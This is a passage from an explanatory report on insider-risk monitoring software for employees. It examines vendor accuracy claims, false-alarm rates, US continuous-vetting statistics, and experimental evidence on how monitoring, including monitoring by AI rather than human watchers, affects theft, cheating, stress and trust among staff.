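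An employer can switch off or weaken nearly all of these protections on its own. A works council, the elected body that represents staff in countries such as Germany, could make this harder by requiring its agreement before the company adds a data source or classifier. Christl also suggests that in many cases employers should use completely separate systems for separate purposes. This would lose some of the cross-checking that can clear an innocent employee, but it would stop a company from searching staff messages for complaints by changing a setting in its theft detector.

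## How the tools perform in daily use

Employers that run insider risk software build up records of every alert and its outcome. These records would show how often the software is right, at least about the people who were investigated. But employers and vendors seldom publish them, and most of the available accuracy figures come from companies that sell the software.

### One false alert in 78

In an introduction to behaviour analytics, Splunk cites a 2021 experiment with a false positive rate of 2.13%. It credits students at Xi'an University of Architecture & Technology but gives no names or title that a buyer could use to find the study. Splunk says the system handled 530 events and sent 103 alerts to an administrator, and that "only one alert out of 78 events was false".

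One in 78 is 1.3%. A rate of 2.13% would fit one error in 47, but Splunk doesn't mention the number 47. It also doesn't explain how the 103 alerts relate to the 78 events. If somebody checked only 78 of the alerts and the other 25 were all false, about a quarter of the alerts were wrong.

Even with the division corrected, the figure is the share of alerts that were false (100% minus the precision), not the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert. If 77 of the 530 events deserved an alert and the other 453 did not, the false positive rate would be 1 in 453, or 0.2%. But if only one event in 10,000 were a threat, about 96% of alerts would be false at that rate, even if the software caught every threat.

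It is also unclear what counted as a true alert. If all 77 were real threats, one event in seven was an attack, a rate no ordinary company experiences. The students presumably counted an alert as true when the event was unusual for that user. If so, the experiment tested whether the software can spot unusual events and provides little evidence about whether it can spot thieves. Splunk calls the detection rates "highly commendable" but gives no number for missed threats.

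*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "false positive rate" for yet another quantity, the share of harmless alerts that the analyst wrongly labels malicious. This rate counts the analyst's mistakes but not the software's. Buyers who are quoted a false positive rate should therefore ask which two numbers it was calculated from.

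### Fewer false alarms than what?

Vendors often claim to reduce false alarms without giving a rate. Splunk sells a feature that marks alerts as false if they closely resemble one that an analyst has already marked as false. In the demonstration in Splunk's *Reduce False Alerts*, an analyst marked one alert about a device's network traffic as false on the first day. The software then marked 37 of the 49 alerts in that category as false over two weeks.

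Splunk had created the alerts artificially and treated all 49 as false, so the demonstration could not show how often the feature would dismiss a real threat. The marked alerts stay visible, which is a sensible precaution. But if the analyst withdraws a mistaken verdict, the software does not withdraw the copies it made of that verdict, and somebody has to find and correct them by hand.

Exabeam, another vendor, starts with scores that experts assign to each kind of unusual event and adjusts them using the customer's data. Exabeam's *A User and Entity Behavior Analytics Scoring System Explained* describes this as a framework that "reduces false positives". The method is reasonable, but a higher threshold also reduces false positives and misses more thieves, so the claim means little without a figure for the change in recall.

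Vendors are more candid in their guidance to customers. Microsoft warns that behaviour analytics can mistake normal behaviour for a threat "on occasion" and can also miss real threats. Splunk's *Detecting insider threats* says analysts should consider it normal to find a number of false threats. Splunk's wording is closer to what we would expect, because when real threats are rare, even an accurate tool can raise many false alarms.

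### Ratings and cost surveys

Buyers often consult research firms such as Gartner and Forrester. Gartner's Magic Quadrant places vendors by their "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision", and Forrester's Wave reports score the current product and the vendor's strategy. Both firms draw on information from vendors and customers' opinions. The reports help buyers judge whether a product has a given feature or whether the vendor is likely to survive, but they provide little evidence about recall, because customers cannot report the thieves their software missed.

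Independent laboratories test other security products. MITRE, a US non-profit, imitates known groups of attackers and publishes what each product detected. There seems to be no comparable public test of insider risk products that reports error rates on ordinary staff. Such a test would need access to a large company's records, as Google and the PRODIGAL team had.

The best-known figures on insider threats come from the Ponemon Institute's cost surveys, which vendors sponsor. DTEX paid for the 2026 edition, and Proofpoint and ObserveIT paid for earlier ones. Although sponsorship does not make the figures wrong, high cost estimates help vendors sell their products. Splunk, for example, opens its introduction to behaviour analytics with a 44% rise in the cost of insider attacks over two years.

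Even if these surveys measure costs accurately, they cannot show whether monitoring works, because they count only the incidents that somebody discovered. A company that installs better software may therefore discover more incidents and report a higher cost. The cost per incident also does not show how many innocent people the company investigated to find the culprit.

### What analysts call a false alarm

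Large organisations usually have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that reviews alerts of all kinds. Its analysts see far more alerts about viruses and network attacks than about dishonest colleagues, but they can at least describe what it is like to work with such tools.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. The researchers asked people about alarms but did not count any, so the 99% in the title is not a measured rate.

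| Statement in the survey | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| My tools frequently produce false positives | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| My tools frequently miss security events | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| I often have to decide whether an automated alert is accurate | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Detection and first analysis need a human | 18 | 0 | 2 |

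When asked about missed events, nearly half the respondents were neutral, probably because analysts see the false alarms they close, but a missed attack produces no alert for them to review.

In the interviews, practitioners attributed most false positives to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the alarm correctly detects activity that has a legitimate explanation. Ines's 340 drawings would be a benign trigger if she was pricing a tender. A vendor can report a very low false positive rate by not counting benign triggers. For the employee, an investigation is equally unpleasant whether or not the alarm was correct.

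The distinction may also explain why studies disagree. Kokulu and colleagues had earlier found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem, contrary to what most academics believed. Both findings could be true if analysts use the term only for alarms not triggered by any real event.

Too many alarms can make analysts stop trusting them. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 attack on the US retailer Target, in which a $1.6 million detection tool detected the attackers' malware. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it, and the attackers stole customers' credit card data. The researchers think scepticism towards the tool may have played a part.

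Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick verdicts. The evidence on fatigue is mostly self-reported by practitioners. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers, and some organisations asked to see the survey questions first, so the sample is far from random. Interviews also cannot measure how often analysts misjudge alerts at the end of a long shift compared with the beginning.

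### When software sorts the alerts

DeepCASE, a research system, is meant to reduce the number of alerts that analysts must review. It groups each alert with those that came before it on the same machine and clusters similar sequences. An analyst labels a sample from each cluster, and the system automatically applies that label to later alerts that resemble the cluster. It sends alerts that fit no cluster to an analyst.

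*On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a detection system on records from a working security operations center. In about five weeks, the network of one educational institution produced 24.5 million alerts from roughly 1,300 devices, or about 19,000 per device. None of the alerts was related to a security incident, so the researchers had to replay ten recorded attacks, which added 616 alerts, to test whether the system could detect them.

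About one alert in 40,000 then belonged to an attack, compared with about one in 230 in the data DeepCASE's creators had tested it on. Teuwen and colleagues found that this rarity made both the system's verdicts and its explanations worse. This problem is separate from the base-rate fallacy because the error rates themselves rose when the system had so few attacks to learn from.

Turning off the noisiest detection rules beforehand helped, though a SOC that does this may miss attacks that only those rules catch. The experiment also made the system look better than it would in practice, because the researchers copied some of the test attacks into its training data. They did this openly, to compare conditions, and do not present the results as a forecast of performance. An insider risk team would have even less data to learn from, because few employers have ten confirmed thefts on record.

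It is also uncertain how much analysts defer to the software's conclusions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment on how analysts use the confidence signals that AI tools attach to alerts, with 25 people from graduate-level courses and 15 practitioners, but leaves it for later because of a lack of resources and ethics clearance. Until somebody runs such tests on insider cases, an employer should not assume that an analyst who agrees with the software has checked its conclusions.

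### Alerts on Americans with security clearances

The US government publishes the largest set of figures on continuous checks of staff. Its continuous vetting programme covers several million civil servants, soldiers and contractors, most of them through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*, so the programme is not behaviour analytics. An arrest record is usually firmer evidence than an unusual download, so one might expect these alerts to be more reliable than those of commercial insider risk software.

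The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025 gives an average of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, or about 45 a year per 1,000. "Actionable" means only that somebody has to review new information. Jones points out in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that such an alert is neither a finding nor a suspension.

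The number of alerts has risen and fallen sharply. In *Personnel Vetting*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Czyz (2026) reported a rise from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025. The council's later chart has no figures on its bars, so Jones measured them and found that actionable alerts peaked near 125,000 in the summer of 2025 and dropped to about 50,000 in the following quarter. The council has not explained the drop. A change in data sources, in rules or in what officials count as an alert seems more likely than such a large change in the conduct of the people enrolled within three months.

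Agencies told GAO that the programme's main benefit was real-time information about their people. DCSA estimates that it identifies problems three years earlier in high-risk jobs and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. If staff are reinvestigated every six years, the interval Jones gives for top-secret clearances in 2017, a problem would arise on average three years before the next reinvestigation. Timing alone could therefore roughly account for the high-risk figure. The estimate supports the claim that the checks are fast, which is a real advantage, but it doesn't measure how often their alerts are correct.

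Figures on outcomes are scarce and old. ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process* reports that 51 people lost their eligibility between May 2016 and December 2017 under the programme's forerunner, which had about 1.1 million people enrolled. The same blog's *Update on DoD Continuous Evaluation Alert Statistics* reports 81,260 alerts from fiscal 2017 to June 2019, mostly about money or criminal conduct. The two periods differ, so these figures can't be used to calculate the alerts' precision. Losing a clearance is also a poor measure of whether an alert was correct, because an employee with real debts may agree to a repayment plan and keep the clearance.

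Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026. The department rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium and 2% high, but that 2% is still about 10,000 alerts. The department's total was about ten times the number of actionable alerts that Jones measured for the whole government earlier in the year, so the two counts must use different units.

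A representative of the contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes. DCSA said that it was still collecting information on how alerts are managed and resolved. The number of DCSA cases in which investigators were following up an alert grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

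One official figure measures errors, though at a much later stage. Before the government can take away a contractor's clearance, it must send a statement of reasons, and lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals review the draft. In one year, the lawyers reviewed 1,024 statements and rejected 90, or about 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate, according to the minutes of an advisory committee (NISPPAC, 2026). These cases include new applications as well as alerts, and officials had investigated every one before the lawyers' review. A private employer that dismisses someone over an alert may have no such review.

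The council's report acknowledges that GAO found 86% of government agencies' data on how long vetting takes to be inaccurate. However, the council does separate alerts with new information from those about something the employee or somebody else had already reported. Private employers could do the same, because software that mostly repeats what staff have disclosed adds little security.

### Figures to demand before buying

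A vendor should be able to supply results from customers of similar size, and a buyer can collect the same figures during a trial. The invented example below covers a company with 4,000 staff over one year.

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Alerts | 600, or 150 per 1,000 staff |
| People flagged | 240, or 60 per 1,000 staff |
| Flagged people confirmed as thieves | 6 |
| Flagged people who had been careless | 54 |
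| Flagged people with an innocent explanation | 180 |
| Thieves discovered by other means | 5, of whom the software had also flagged 1 |
| Innocent people flagged on the night shift | 30 of 200 staff |
| Innocent people flagged on the day shift | 150 of 3,800 staff |

The vendor has to state whether it is counting alerts or people, because the same year produced 600 alerts about 240 people. It also has to say what counts as a success. Precision per person is 25% (60 of 240) if carelessness counts, but 2.5% if only theft does. "Confirmed" should mean that there was evidence beyond the alert and the analyst's decision to mark it as confirmed, such as the files turning up at a competitor.

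The software identified six thieves and the company discovered five by other means. One was in both groups, so the company knows of ten, and the base rate is at least 10 in 4,000, or 0.25%. A buyer should compare this with the base rate in any test the vendor cites. In the experiment that Splunk cites, roughly 15% of events would have had to warrant an alert.

Missed cases are the hardest to count. The software found six of the ten known thieves, but its recall is probably below 60% because the ten exclude thieves whom nobody caught. The five exposed by tips, customers or the police are a fairer test because the software played no part in finding them. It had flagged one of those five, which suggests a recall of about 20%. Five cases are very few, and thieves who attract tips may be unusual, so the company should pool several years of cases or add simulated thefts. Random checks on unflagged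 staff would help less. Four of the 3,760 unflagged people are known thieves, so a check of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them, and it would intrude on at least 96 others.

Error rates can differ between groups of staff. Overall, the software flagged 4.5% of staff for behavior that had an innocent explanation, but the rate was 15% on the night shift and 4% on the day shift. The buyer should also ask for error rates by role and length of service, and find out whether the vendor can reduce gaps between groups without missing more thieves.

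## Experiments on how people behave when watched

Monitoring could deter employees from theft if they believe it would catch them, even if it never catches anyone. It could also make them behave worse. Experiments have found both effects, mostly with minor misconduct such as cheating on a task or pocketing the money for a drink.

A simple model from economics shows how both can happen. An employee steals if:

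gain > chance of getting caught × penalty + moral cost

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) describes theft at work as depending roughly on the chance of getting caught and on how much stealing bothers the employee. Monitoring deters theft by raising the chance of getting caught. The rival prediction is that monitoring also makes stealing bother employees less, because people who feel watched or distrusted feel less obliged to behave well.

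Suppose a buyer at Ines's firm could sell pump drawings for €8,000 but would lose €50,000 in earnings if caught. Without monitoring, he thinks he has a 5% chance of getting caught, which is an expected loss of €2,500. His conscience deters him as much as losing another €6,000 would. The total of €8,500 exceeds the gain, so he stays honest. The company then installs monitoring software that he resents, and his conscience now deters him only as much as a €2,000 loss would. If he thinks the software raises his chance of getting caught to 20%, the total is €12,000 and he still stays honest. If he thinks the chance is only 8%, the total is €6,000 and he steals the drawings. Monitoring may therefore increase theft if employees resent it but don't think it makes them much more likely to get caught.

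### More cheating under surveillance

In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues summarise the research behind their journal article *Stripped of agency* (2023). They first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey can't show that monitoring caused this behaviour, because employers may introduce monitoring where staff already break the rules.

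The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 US employees. They gave everyone a series of tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who thought they were under surveillance cheated more. The summary gives no effect sizes, so an employer can't use it to estimate how much extra misconduct to expect.

To explain the extra cheating, Thiel and colleagues conclude that surveillance makes people feel less responsible for their own actions, so they do things they would otherwise consider immoral. In questionnaires, monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but people who cheat also have a motive to blame the supervisor, so the questionnaires are weaker evidence for it than the experiment is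 for the extra cheating.

Fair treatment reduced the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the promised cash. Monitored participants cheated less when they felt justly treated. The researchers recommend that employers consult staff before installing the software and let them see their own data, but they expect monitoring to weaken people's sense of responsibility somewhat even in a fair workplace.

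The summary contains no mention of punishment for participants caught cheating. In terms of the model, the experiment may have made cheating feel less wrong while hardly raising the expected penalty. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter specific acts when punishment follows quickly, citing theft by restaurant workers as an example.

### Theft-detection software in 392 restaurants

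That example comes from Pierce and colleagues, who studied 392 restaurants in five US chains between 2010 and 2012. In the most common form of theft by servers, two tables order the same drink and the first pays in cash. The server then moves the drink from the first bill to the second table's bill, reprints the first bill without it and keeps the difference. A program called Restaurant Guard searched the sales records for six such tricks and sent managers a weekly report that named the servers.

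The chains installed the program at different times in different restaurants, following the schedule of the vendor's installation team. This let the researchers compare restaurants that already had it with those still waiting, a method called difference-in-differences:

outcome = restaurant's usual level + effect of that week everywhere + β × (1 if the program is running, otherwise 0) + chance variation

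For example, if weekly theft fell by $30 where the program was running and by $6 elsewhere, β would be −$24. The vendor also ran its detection program on old sales records, so the researchers could count suspected thefts that occurred before managers received any reports.

| Weekly figure per restaurant | Average in the data | Change with the program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Theft identified | $108 | −$24 (22%) |
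| Total revenue | $43,697 | +$2,975 (7%) |
| Drink revenue | $8,879 | +$927 (10.5%) |
| Tips as a share of the bill | 14.8% | +0.3 points |

Nearly all the fall in theft came from existing staff changing their behaviour. When the researchers compared each server only with their own past, identified theft fell by 5 to 6 cents an hour, the same as when they compared whole restaurants. Servers with suspected thefts on record became more likely to leave, but they seldom left in the two weeks after a report, which suggests that most quit rather than being fired. Managers were reluctant to fire people because training replacements is expensive, and most seem to have simply told staff about the program.

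The increase in revenue was more than 100 times the decrease in identified theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips. The program may also have stopped a lot of theft that was too subtle for it to report, or left managers with more time to run the restaurant. The data cannot separate these explanations. The chains introduced weekly rankings of servers at the same time, which could have raised sales, but sales also rose among bartenders, who were not ranked.

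The same program both deterred theft and measured it, which weakens the study. If servers learned which tricks it detected and switched to others, such as taking bottles from the storeroom, measured theft would fall even if actual theft didn't. The rise in revenue makes it unlikely that servers merely changed their methods, though the researchers acknowledge that other kinds of theft may have increased. The reduction in weekly theft grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, which suggests that the effect wasn't just a brief reaction to something new, although some restaurants had no data for the third month.

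The study is strong evidence that monitoring can deter employees from stealing. Similarly, in an earlier field experiment by Nagin and colleagues, some call-centre workers reported fewer invented donations when the risk of an audit rose.

However, theft was far more common in these restaurants than theft of trade secrets is in an ordinary company. Of the 22,150 servers and bartenders in the data, 4,034 (18%) had a suspected theft on record before the program arrived. At that base rate, the detector in the earlier example of 10,000 staff would be correct for 95% of the people it flagged, instead of 7%. The vendor had also designed Restaurant Guard to let doubtful cases pass, to avoid falsely accusing servers. Honest servers therefore had little to fear from it, and many seem to have benefited, since the weekly hours of servers with no suspected theft on record rose by 2.25 on average.

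### Conduct that the employer does not check

Monitoring one kind of behavior can change other kinds. Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired 91 students in Germany to identify the value and country of origin of 780 euro coins, worth €114.70. The students took the coins home and chose a time the next day to return them. They could do the job badly, return the coins late or steal some, but the researchers told them only about checks on the quality of their work.

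| | No check | One box in four checked, €1 penalty | One box in four checked, €15 penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Students | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A student who failed the stricter check lost three-quarters of the full €20 payment. The small penalty had no effect. Based on the averages, students facing the large penalty made about a third fewer mistakes, though the paper reports 40%. This improvement is uncertain because students varied far more than the paper's statistical model assumes. A simple comparison gives a difference of 3.3 mistakes with a standard error of about 3.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

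The clearest change was in punctuality. With either penalty, students were about 35 percentage points more likely to return the coins late. Belot and Schröder argue that the students resented the distrust and retaliated in the way that did them the least harm. Extra care with the coins does not seem to explain the delays, since students who reported spending longer on the job were no later than others. The average delay was under ten minutes, which would matter little to an employer.

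Theft did not change, but three thieves in each group are too few to show that monitoring has no effect on it. Three thieves among 30 students is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The researchers also never told the students about any check for missing coins, so the experiment tests whether the effect of distrust extends to theft, not whether checking for theft would deter it.

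Control may harm difficult work more than easy work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short jobs, researchers paid 693 people to extract details from photographs of lacrosse matches. After a first set of 20 pictures, they told one group that anyone who declared more than 8 of the next 20 unreadable would lose their pay. Workers could evade this limit by typing in false details, which the researchers allowed on purpose so that any change would reflect how people react to control itself. Output fell by 5.5% on average, but by 8.7% among the half who had spent more time on the first set and by 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures. It did not change significantly on the easiest third.

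People may also respond to constant observation by hiding harmless things. For *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), three students worked undercover on the production lines of a vast mobile phone factory in southern China. Managers could see across the whole floor, and workers hid some of what they did, even when it helped production. In a field experiment that followed, giving groups of workers modestly more privacy improved their lines' performance, and the improvement lasted. Bernstein thinks privacy let workers try out better methods and avoid distractions.

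Concealment of this kind would be a problem for behaviour analytics. If designers at Ines's firm started discussing unfinished ideas on private phones because they feared unusual activity would raise their scores, the software's picture of normal work would become less accurate. Confidential conversations would also move to devices the company doesn't control.

### AI and human watchers

Most of this research predates software that judges employees without a human. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested whether people react differently to being watched by an algorithm than by a person. In two of their four studies, students met on Zoom to invent ideas for a theme park. Some believed a research assistant was watching them, and others believed an AI was. The "AI" was a Zoom account called "AI Technology Feed", with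 no AI behind it. After three minutes, the supposed watcher told the students in each group that they were not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on a second task.

| | AI watcher | Human watcher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ideas per student, 157 students | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Students who criticised the surveillance | 31% | 7% |
| Ideas per student, repeat with 117 students | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Students who criticised the surveillance, repeat | 12% | 0% |

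In the repeat, the researchers made the two conditions more alike, for example by having the human watcher send the criticism in writing, as the AI did. Students under the AI also felt less free, which could statistically account for the extra criticism but not for the lower number of ideas, so it remains unclear why they performed worse.

The purpose of surveillance can matter more than who carries it out. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where an algorithm or a person analysed their calls. When the analysis was meant to evaluate them, their intention to quit averaged 5.2 out of 7 with the algorithm and 4.9 with the person, a difference that could be due to chance. When it was meant to help them improve, the averages were 4.3 and 4.6. People can easily misjudge how they would feel in an imaginary job, but the result is discouraging for insider risk monitoring,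 which exists to find suspects and which employers can hardly present as a way to help staff improve.

None of the four studies included an unmonitored group or measured cheating. All four tested an algorithm without the human analyst who normally reviews insider risk alerts.

In November 2024, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026, *When an AI Judges Your Work*) paid 208 online workers in the US to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Half the workers knew that ChatGPT would grade them, and the others expected a graduate student. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). For a given length, their captions scored 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower, whether people or an AI graded them.

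Workers with the AI judge were also more likely to use outside tools, measured mainly by whether they pasted in text. The share rose by 9.7 percentage points, from roughly 10% to 20%. The researchers had not blocked pasting, so this is not clear evidence of cheating, but it does suggest that people take more shortcuts when they expect no human to read their work.

How much people lie outright may depend as much on whether they know the rules of a check as on who carries it out. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had participants privately see a random number and report it, and higher reports earned more money. A human or a machine might then verify the report, and a false one could bring a large penalty. When participants knew how the check worked, they exaggerated by about as much with a machine as with a human. When the process was ambiguous, they exaggerated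 more with the machine. Fewer people told small lies, and participants tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum.

Keeping thresholds secret may therefore encourage some people to take bigger risks, but security teams have a good reason to do so, because thieves who knew the thresholds could stay just below them. A company could tell staff which acts it checks, such as copying drawings to a private USB drive, without revealing the thresholds, although the experiment did not test this compromise.

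People do not always react badly to being managed by an AI. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 workers do repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI or a mixture of the two. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but the workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. They reacted less emotionally to its judgments than to a human's. Dong and colleagues warn that this could make it easier to exploit staff, because employers no longer face the anger that usually restrains harsh managers. A lack of complaints about monitoring software is therefore not proof that staff consider it fair or that it is fair.

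The results may disagree with the Zoom studies because the tasks differed. Inventing ideas is open-ended, and an interruption can easily disrupt it. The kind of judgment may also explain the disagreement, since the students received curt public criticism and the workers received a rating. Attitudes to AI are also changing quickly. Schlund and Zitek registered three of their studies in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots were common in offices, and people who now use AI every day may react differently.

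### When insider risk monitoring is likely to deter

The restaurant study and the cheating experiment are compatible if the effect of monitoring depends on which acts it looks for and what happens when it finds them. Restaurant Guard looked for a few acts that everyone recognised as theft, and a manager could confront a server with the bill. Servers also had an honest way to replace the lost income. In the cheating experiment, people knew only that they were being watched, with no clear link between a particular act and a punishment. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by varying all these conditions in one workplace.

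Insider risk monitoring resembles the restaurant program in some respects only.

| Condition | Restaurant Guard | Insider risk monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Acts it looks for | Six known tricks | Narrow under fixed rules, very broad under anomaly detection |
| Risk to honest staff | Low, because it reported only blatant cases | Most flagged people are innocent when threats are rare |
| Consequences for thieves | Managers knew within a week, but seldom fired anyone | Dismissal or prison, but rarely and often much later |
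| What staff know | Most managers seem to have told them about it | Depends on the employer and the law |
| Honest alternative to theft | Earning more tips | Usually none that pays at once |

Fixed rules come closest to meeting these conditions. If Ines's employer announces that it checks for drawings sent to private email accounts, and its software blocks such a message and explains why, employees can see what the employer forbids and that it enforces the ban. Scores based on unusual behaviour, mood or job searches meet few of the conditions. Being honest doesn't stop an employee's score from rising, so honest employees have reason to resent the scoring, and would-be thieves get little idea of what to avoid.

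Severe penalties make deterrence more likely, since an engineer who expects 32 months in prison has far more to lose than a waiter who expects a private talk with the manager. But a penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of getting caught, and even Google's system found just three or four of 15 simulated attackers. Staff don't usually know such figures, so they may overestimate the software and stay honest, at least until a colleague gets away with something.

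Deterrence also works only on people who weigh the consequences. It does nothing against an outsider using a stolen password, and little against someone who mistypes an email address. Negligence and mistakes account for more than half the cost in Ponemon's survey. The euro coin experiment provides only weak evidence that checks with heavy penalties make people more careful.

None of these experiments used insider risk software, and measuring its effect on serious theft would take a very large trial. Suppose one employee in 1,000 steals secrets each year and monitoring halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 47,000 employees with monitoring and 47,000 without it for a year, and discover every theft in both groups.

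A large employer could more easily test the effect on common breaches, such as copying confidential files to private drives. It could introduce the software at its sites in random order, much as the restaurant chains did by accident, and record breaches at every site from the start. It would also need to track outcomes the software is not meant to change, such as resignations, lateness and using private phones for work, because the experiments suggest that resentment may appear there first.

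## Studies of stress, trust and silence among monitored staff

Monitoring can make staff stressed, distrustful or silent even if it leads no one to steal. Psychologists have studied these reactions since the 1980s, but mostly in research on electronic performance monitoring.

### Two meta-analyses

Two teams have combined the studies in meta-analyses, which average many results and give larger samples more weight. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. The same team later expanded the analysis to 94 samples and 23,461 people, and found more stress among monitored workers but no evidence that monitoring improves performance. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 233 results from 70 samples. Both teams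 drew on the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals. Zero means no relationship, and a minus sign means the outcome was lower among monitored staff.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
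| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | No separate figure | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These correlations are small. If an employer monitors half its staff and the correlation between monitoring and stress is 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored employee would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time. This assumes that stress follows a bell curve in both groups. The figure would be 50% with no relationship and 61% with a correlation of 0.19. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect matters when people work under monitoring for years.

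The average effects of monitoring on performance are close to zero, but individual studies disagree. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, counted nine studies in which monitoring improved performance, four in which it reduced performance and seven that found no effect. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China at two points in time and linked better performance to monitoring meant to develop staff and to what they call preventive monitoring. Monitoring does not seem to lower performance much on average, which is the useful result for employers who buy insider risk software, since they don't buy it to raise output.

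Neither meta-analysis gives an average effect on trust. Kalischko and Riedl counted five studies in which monitoring reduced trust, three in which it increased trust and one with no effect. For commitment to the employer, nine results were negative, one was positive and four showed no effect. These tallies give a survey of 50 people the same weight as one of 5,000, so they show the usual direction of the effect but not its size.

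### Stress in the laboratory and at work

The evidence that monitoring causes stress is weaker than the narrow confidence intervals suggest. Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in 13 laboratory samples (0.00) and a correlation of 0.16 in 21 workplace samples. Survey figures in California Labor Lab's *the impacts of electronic monitoring on worker mental health* show that 56% of electronically monitored workers feel stressed at work, compared with 40% of other workers. If the two groups are equally large, that is also a correlation of 0.16.

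Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory studies underestimate the effect, because a student who folds paper aeroplanes for an experiment has no salary or career at stake. But the workplace studies could overestimate it. Employers can most easily monitor simple, repetitive work, such as answering calls, which may be stressful even without monitoring. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to monitoring at random, and on average they found no effect. Both explanations are probably partly right.

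Monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 in samples where the system gave employees feedback, and −0.02 in samples where it gave none. However, all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, and three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, so the gap may reflect only the difference in setting. It is poor evidence that insider risk software, which rarely tells employees their scores, causes less stress.

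Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, collected 391 questionnaires from German industrial workers at 29 firms and asked which of 15 monitoring practices their firm used. When they compared firms, average stress was 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale for each additional practice that a firm's staff reported on average. Satisfaction and engagement did not differ reliably with the number of practices.

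How workers interpreted the monitoring seemed to matter more for stress than how much of it they noticed. Within firms, stress had a correlation of 0.40 with the belief that the employer collected data to control staff, and 0.13 with the number of monitoring practices workers noticed. Stressed workers may also be quicker to believe that their employer is trying to control them.

### More misconduct on average

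The correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive work behaviour is the most relevant to insider risk. Monitored employees, or colleagues reporting on them, reported slightly more conduct such as private web browsing or breaking rules. The figure comes from 11 samples with 2,815 people in total. Only one sample came from a laboratory, and most of the studies cannot show whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first. The cheating experiment by Thiel's team is better evidence that monitoring can cause misconduct.

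Siegel and colleagues had not planned to analyze this outcome. They added it after a reviewer suggested it, so they probably did not choose it because the result was interesting.

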